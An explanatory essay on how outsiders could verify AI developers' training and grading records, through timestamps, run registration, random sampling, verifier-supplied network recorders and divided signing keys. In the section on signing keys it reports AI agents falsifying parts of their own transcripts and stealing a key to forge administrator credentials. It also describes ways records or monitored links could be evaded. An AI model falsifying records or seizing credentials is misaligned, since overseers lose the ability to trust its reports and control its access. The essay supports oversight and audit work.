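Outside suppliers can confirm how many machines a developer used, but almost all the evidence of how it graded a model comes from the developer. Whether the developer could invent that evidence later depends on what outsiders received at the time. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, Cankaya proposes giving outsiders much more than they have now. Recorders on a data center's network links would send hashes of the traffic to a verifier, such as a rival government.

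The table compares this proposal with existing arrangements. For each, it shows whether someone would discover an entry that was changed later, backdated, or untrue from the start, or an event that nobody recorded.

| Arrangement | Altered | Backdated | False | Missing | Who holds the proof | Who has a reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log held only by the developer | No | No | No | No | The developer | Its own staff |
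| Certificate Transparency | Yes | Yes, if dated before the last signed tree head | If the site's owner notices | Usually, because browsers reject unlogged certificates | Monitors and witnesses | Site owners and browser makers |
| Signed checkpoints and attestations | If an outsider has the original signature or hash | Only with an outside timestamp | Rarely | Rarely | Anyone with a copy of the signed file | Customers and auditors |
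| Re-running sampled steps | If the developer committed to the record first | If the developer committed to the record first | Often, with enough samples | Not a separate hidden run | The verifier has hashes; the developer has checkpoints | Auditors and other researchers |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In documents already sent to the AI Office | In documents already sent to the AI Office | If the Office asks and the records survive | Rarely | Mostly the developer | The AI Office |
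| US state laws and White House Accord | In documents already published or submitted | In documents already published or submitted | Through an auditor, whistleblower or lawsuit | Rarely | Mostly the developer | Attorneys general, opponents in court, hired auditors |
| Drug batch records | Usually, unless an administrator rewrites the audit trail | Sometimes | Through inspections and tests | Sometimes, through yields | The manufacturer | FDA inspectors |
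| Financial records | Usually, unless an administrator rewrites the audit trail | Sometimes | If a bank or other counterparty checks | If a counterparty has a matching record | The firm, its auditor and counterparties | Regulators and investors |
| Network recorders (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Often, in sampled traffic | Often, within the monitored area | The verifier has hashes; the developer has the data | The other parties to an agreement |

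Altered and backdated entries are the easier faults to catch. An outsider needs only a copy or hash from the right time and a reason to compare it with the file.

A record can be consistent and still untrue, so a checker needs evidence from a second source, such as a bank's books, a culture plate or a repeated calculation, to catch false and missing entries. With the training ledger of Xu and colleagues, for example, an auditor confirms that the listed documents match the committed dataset, the hash chain is unbroken, its first and last entries match the right models, and the recorded metrics agree with the rest. The auditor doesn't repeat any training steps, so a carefully invented ledger could pass all these checks.

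People also need a reason to check records. Site owners search for false certificates because one could harm them. Employees came forward at Ranbaxy and Deloitte Brazil, and an inspector searched the document room at Dabur. An AI developer's customers have little to gain from reading a grader's logs, so checking them would fall to a regulator, an auditor or the developer's own staff.

### Six records behind one claim

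Suppose a developer runs reinforcement learning for 100 days from January 2027 and releases the model in June. The developer states that one language model with fixed instructions graded all 10 million episodes, that this grader read only the final answers, and that staff reviewed 1% of the scores. In fact, engineers used a second grader for two days in February. It read the reasoning traces and scored 200,000 episodes, 2% of the total. In September, a regulator asks for evidence. The developer could offer six kinds of record. The costs given below for inventing each kind are rough assumptions.

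*Configuration.* Someone could, in minutes, write a false settings file that names the stated grader. A hash of the real settings, deposited when the second grader went into use, would expose the forgery. But if nobody recorded the February change, the developer might not need to forge anything, because the genuine file from January still names the stated grader and matches its hash. The best protection is training software that will not load a grader without a log entry.

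Grader call records contain the exact text each grader received and the score it returned. In September, the developer could create replacement records by running the stated grader on the 200,000 stored answers, which would cost about $3,000 at 3,000 tokens per call and $5 per million tokens. Hourly hashes of the original calls would expose the replacements. Without those hashes, the checkpoints might still reveal them. If the stated grader and the one actually used disagreed on 3% of the episodes, 6,000 scores would change, and the recorded weight updates would no longer follow from the scores in the file. An auditor could find this by repeating an affected update, provided the developer had kept the checkpoints from before and after it.

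*Checkpoints.* Genuine checkpoints that fit the claim would be by far the most expensive record to produce, because the developer would have to retrain from February with the stated grader. If the original reinforcement learning cost $40 million, repeating the last 60 days would cost about $24 million. The repeat would almost certainly end with different weights from the released model, so hashes of either the old checkpoints or the released weights would expose it. A forger might spend much less if the checker's tolerance were loose, as the attacks on Proof-of-Learning showed. It would be cheapest to claim that the February checkpoints were deleted under an ordinary storage policy. An outsider couldn't tell whether that was true unless a log had recorded the deletion.

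*Human review notes.* Staff supposedly reviewed 100,000 scores. An AI model could write that many short notes for a few hundred dollars. If each reviewer had signed the notes and the developer had deposited their hashes daily, notes added later would be detectable. An auditor could also compare the number of reviews with the staff time available, much as a drug plant checks its yield. At three minutes each, 100,000 reviews take 5,000 hours, or about nine people working full time for the 100 days. If the payroll shows only two reviewers, either most of the notes are invented or the reviews were very quick.

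A memo explaining why the developer thought its oversight method was sound might take an hour to make up afterwards, or a minute with an AI model. No calculation depends on the memo, so an auditor would find it hard to expose through a contradiction. The auditor could show that it was written late only if the original memo had an outside timestamp, or if the developer's rules required such memos to go into a witnessed log.

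The developer writes the final documentation after the run, so a late date is no sign of fabrication. Filing a copy with the AI Office would prevent secret revisions but wouldn't show that the first version was true. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how well auditors could find problems in research by AI systems, such as reporting only the most favorable results. Auditors did about as well as chance when they had only the finished paper, and much better when they also had the logs and code.

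The records that a regulator can read most easily, the memo and the documentation, are also among the easiest to invent. Checkpoints are much harder to fake, but most developers delete them first because they are so large.

### Hidden runs and discarded runs

A developer could also present genuine records of the wrong run. Suppose it trained one model with the stated grader and a second with a faster grader, then released the second model with the first model's records. An auditor can prevent this by requiring an unbroken chain of records that ends at the hash of the released weights. Tan and colleagues tie their signed claims to a particular model's files in this way.

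A hidden run can still affect a properly logged one, for example if the final model learned to imitate unlogged expert models. The log therefore needs the hash and history of every model that supplied training data or starting weights.

Selection is a different problem, because a developer can mislead people with records that are entirely accurate. Suppose it wants to show that a new oversight method produces models that describe their reasoning honestly. It trains ten models, and each has a 20% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is:

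1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If a developer trains a model ten times and publishes only the records of the successful run, every hash will be correct, but readers won't know about the other nine. Training several versions is normal and often sensible, so a ban would be a mistake, but readers need to know how many there were and what happened to them.

Under numbered registration, the developer would deposit a hash of its plan with an outside registrar before each run, and the registrar would issue the next number in a sequence. The developer would later report an outcome for every number: released, used to train another model, abandoned or failed. A run that crashed and restarted could keep its number, with the restart logged. An auditor who saw records for run 47 could then ask about runs 38 to 46.

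Nguyen and colleagues' SciCheck ledger and Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses system already register attempts in a similar way. A registrar for frontier developers would need a size threshold, perhaps 1% of the computation planned for the final model, so that engineers could try small ideas without registering them. A developer could stay below the threshold by splitting a large run into smaller ones, unless the rule counted linked runs together.

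Registration depends on the developer honestly reporting each run. To find unregistered runs, someone has to compare the register with other evidence, such as cloud bills, power use or network traffic.

### Timestamps, samples and checkpoints

Outside timestamps should come first, because they are cheap and can settle most disputes about dates. A developer that deposits its grading rules before training can't later adjust them to fit the results. But it could deposit ten sets of rules and reveal only the set that gives good results. Numbered registration prevents this by allowing one plan per run, with dated amendments.

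The outside copy should exist as early as possible. In the public leaderboard that Liu and Sharma built, the trainer's machine streams each new link of the hash chain to the verifier's website during training, so the verifier would already have the links for yesterday's entries if the trainer tried to change them. The leaderboard can also record an evaluation's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't verify the scoring procedure, so it would not have detected the second grader in the example.

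Random sampling can catch that kind of fault. According to Cankaya's calculations, if 300 randomly chosen records all pass a reliable check, the checker can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all the records are faulty. With 3,000 clean records, the limit falls to 0.1%. These numbers barely depend on the size of the run. In the example, where 2% of the episodes had the wrong grader, a sample of 300 would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them.

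Nguyen and colleagues warn that if a checker reveals during training which segments it has chosen, a trainer who has seen the last choice knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. A checker that has to choose during the run can avoid this by making an independent random choice for each segment, so that the trainer can't predict later choices from earlier ones.

An outsider must also be able to sample from the complete set of records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how difficult this is even when the developer cooperates. Two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted transcripts and supplied broader datasets after they pointed out gaps. But OpenAI chose the dates in scope,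 which excluded the later break-in to its own systems, and the data still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. A log with a fixed count of entries would have let the investigators measure such gaps more precisely.

AI auditors could make larger samples practical. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and version of the code in an organized tree. An AI auditor searched these records for errors the researchers had planted and achieved an F1 score of 96.5%, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct. People who could use the auditor reported planted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code. This is good evidence for organizing records well, but a forger could design errors to escape an AI auditor. METR, which had to delegate much of its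 reading to AI agents, describes those agents as often unreliable.

Saved checkpoints allow the most thorough checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that re-running parts of a training run could verify practically all of its properties if the developer gave the full transcript to a data center that both sides trusted. It also describes the more ambitious goal of proving that no other feasible transcript would lead to the weights that the chips recorded. Such methods remain untested on reinforcement learning.

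For this, a developer could keep only the checkpoints on either side of each grader change, plus a random selection that an outsider draws soon after the developer deposits the checkpoints' hashes. A developer that wanted to hide something would then not know which stretches of the run it could safely delete.

### Recorders that the developer does not run

All these remedies rely on the developer to put the right records into the log in the first place. Cankaya's design addresses this by giving the job of recording to devices that the verifier supplies. It would work as follows:

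1. *Record.* A simple device copies the traffic on a network link and hashes it in groups of packets, without interpreting the contents.
2. *Send the hashes out.* Both the developer and the verifier receive them. The developer recalculates each hash to make sure that the device isn't leaking secrets.
3. *Keep the data on site.* The developer stores the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, with a list that explains what each stretch contains.
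4. *Challenge.* The verifier later picks hashes at random. The developer loads the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside its own facility.
5. *Repeat and compare.* At least three computers from separate supply chains, trusted respectively by the developer, the verifier and a third party, check the data and repeat the computation. They release a result only if they agree.

If the developer can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, or the computers produce different results, the parties investigate. The verifier can also recheck old data with better software, so a forger would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet.

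In the example, this system could catch the second grader if the grader ran on separate machines and its inputs crossed a monitored link. The verifier would hold hashes of the traffic containing the reasoning traces, so the developer could not replace that traffic in September. If the grader shared a group of machines with the model in training, its inputs might never cross a monitored link. Cankaya would monitor a training run either by drawing a boundary around the whole cluster or by recording the very fast connections inside it. Recording those connections would probably require random sampling of the traffic.

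A boundary is useful only if nothing crosses it unseen, so Cankaya assumes guards, cameras and inspections, along with measures against hidden radio or power-line signals. The verifier could also check for hidden jobs by filling a machine's free memory with random data and then requiring the machine to return random parts of it quickly. A machine using that memory for another job couldn't answer in time.

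The strongest argument for this approach is that a cheater has to avoid detection every time. Even a moderate chance of discovery can deter a government or company that would lose a great deal if caught. But the deterrent weakens if a cheater can blame a mismatch on a hardware fault, and the draft does not settle how to investigate mismatches. Nobody has built the complete system, and engineers still need to find out what traffic enters and leaves an AI data center, how to split very fast optical signals reliably, and how to install the recorders securely.

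Verifying an agreement between rival governments is much harder than auditing one company. For an audit, an outside firm could run a single recorder between the training cluster and the grading service. The recorder would not detect a grader that bypassed the service, but it would make an accidental or hurried change much harder to hide.

Recorders could eventually be built into the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates on-chip logging of weights as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to five years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that hardware records might one day show whether a developer trained a model to follow a particular written constitution, but says it is an open problem how to do this without exposing private information.

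### Who should hold the signing keys

AI agents now write much of the code and many of the records at leading developers. OpenAI reported that agents changed its evaluation settings in July 2026, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. According to OpenAI, the July activity targeted its automated evaluation systems but did not affect the records that those systems reviewed (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*, 2026).

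Agents have also falsified records of their own work. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents believed the grader would read their transcripts and looked for ways to change them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Hashing those transcripts afterwards would have preserved the false parts. A trustworthy record of an agent's actions has to come from software the agent can't access.

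Someone who obtains the key that signs training records may also be able to forge them. OpenAI's technical report describes an incident in which agents obtained a key that signed administrator credentials for an internal software repository and used it to forge a credential. Six days later, agents based on a different model found copies of the key material in readable storage and regained administrator access. That key did not sign training records, but a developer that stored its record-signing keys in the same environment would run the same risk.

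Liu and Sharma reduce the damage from a stolen key by using each key for only one training step. Someone who steals the key for one step can't use it to sign a new version of an earlier step's entry. This doesn't help if the developer controls the key-generating program from the start, so the method protects better against intruders than against the developer.

A sensible arrangement would divide the keys by purpose. Each employee and AI agent would sign with an individual key, so an auditor could see who made a change. The recorder's key would stay in protected hardware that neither the training team nor its agents could use. The company would sign its final documentation so it could not disown its claims. Outside organizations, preferably several, would hold the keys that certify the date and order of the records. Management could still lie about the training, but it could not backdate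 a record without help from those organizations.

### Cost, secrecy, personal data and speed

Developers can reasonably object to the heavier measures, because exact repetition slows training, checkpoints fill petabytes of storage, and investigations take a lot of expert time. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI provided free. But hashes, timestamps and registration cost very little, and sampling stays affordable because the sample doesn't have to grow with the run. Regrading 300 episodes would cost about $5 at the prices in the example. Cankaya's target is for the full recording system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Regulators could start with the cheap measures and reserve recorders for the largest runs.

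Secrecy is a stronger objection, because graders and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Outsiders can hold hashes without learning what is in the files, and auditors can examine the files on the developer's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and a procedure for disputes. This shows that a frontier developer can admit outsiders without publishing its methods. But the access is voluntary, so a developer could withdraw it if assessors asked questions it did not want to answer.

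Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need to show auditors the files. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as prototypes. It also describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first proves that committed data produced committed weights and later answers auditors' questions about them. Proving individual grader calls may be practical sooner. Cankaya cites a system that takes about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving one pass for each of 300 sampled calls would take about 67 GPU-hours. A larger grader would take more, and the auditor would also need proof that the input contained no reasoning trace.

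Personal data creates a conflict between keeping evidence and deleting it. Some reinforcement learning episodes may include users' conversations, and entries in an append-only log can't be removed. To allow deletion, each entry can hold only a hash of the record combined with a long random number. If the developer deletes both the record and the number, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the person. The developer would then log the deletion in a new entry, with the date and reason.

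A dishonest developer could use privacy as an excuse to delete awkward episodes. An auditor can limit this by sampling episodes before routine deletion and by comparing deletion rates over time. If the developer normally deletes 0.5% of its episodes but deleted 40% of those from two days in February, the auditor would have good reason to ask why.

Finally, researchers worry that record-keeping would slow them down. Much of their work is trying things that fail, and few would want to file a plan for every attempt. Small experiments can stay outside the system, as they do in SciCheck, and software can record most of a large run automatically. Good records can also save time. In one of Queen and colleagues' projects, AI auditors found that the research agents had gained access to test data. The team used the saved history to find the round where this happened, restored an earlier version and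 repeated only the affected work.

Requiring a second person to approve changes during a run unavoidably causes some delay. A developer could limit this rule to changes in what a grader reads or how it scores. It could also let engineers make urgent repairs before getting approval, if the software logs each repair immediately and a colleague reviews it within a day.
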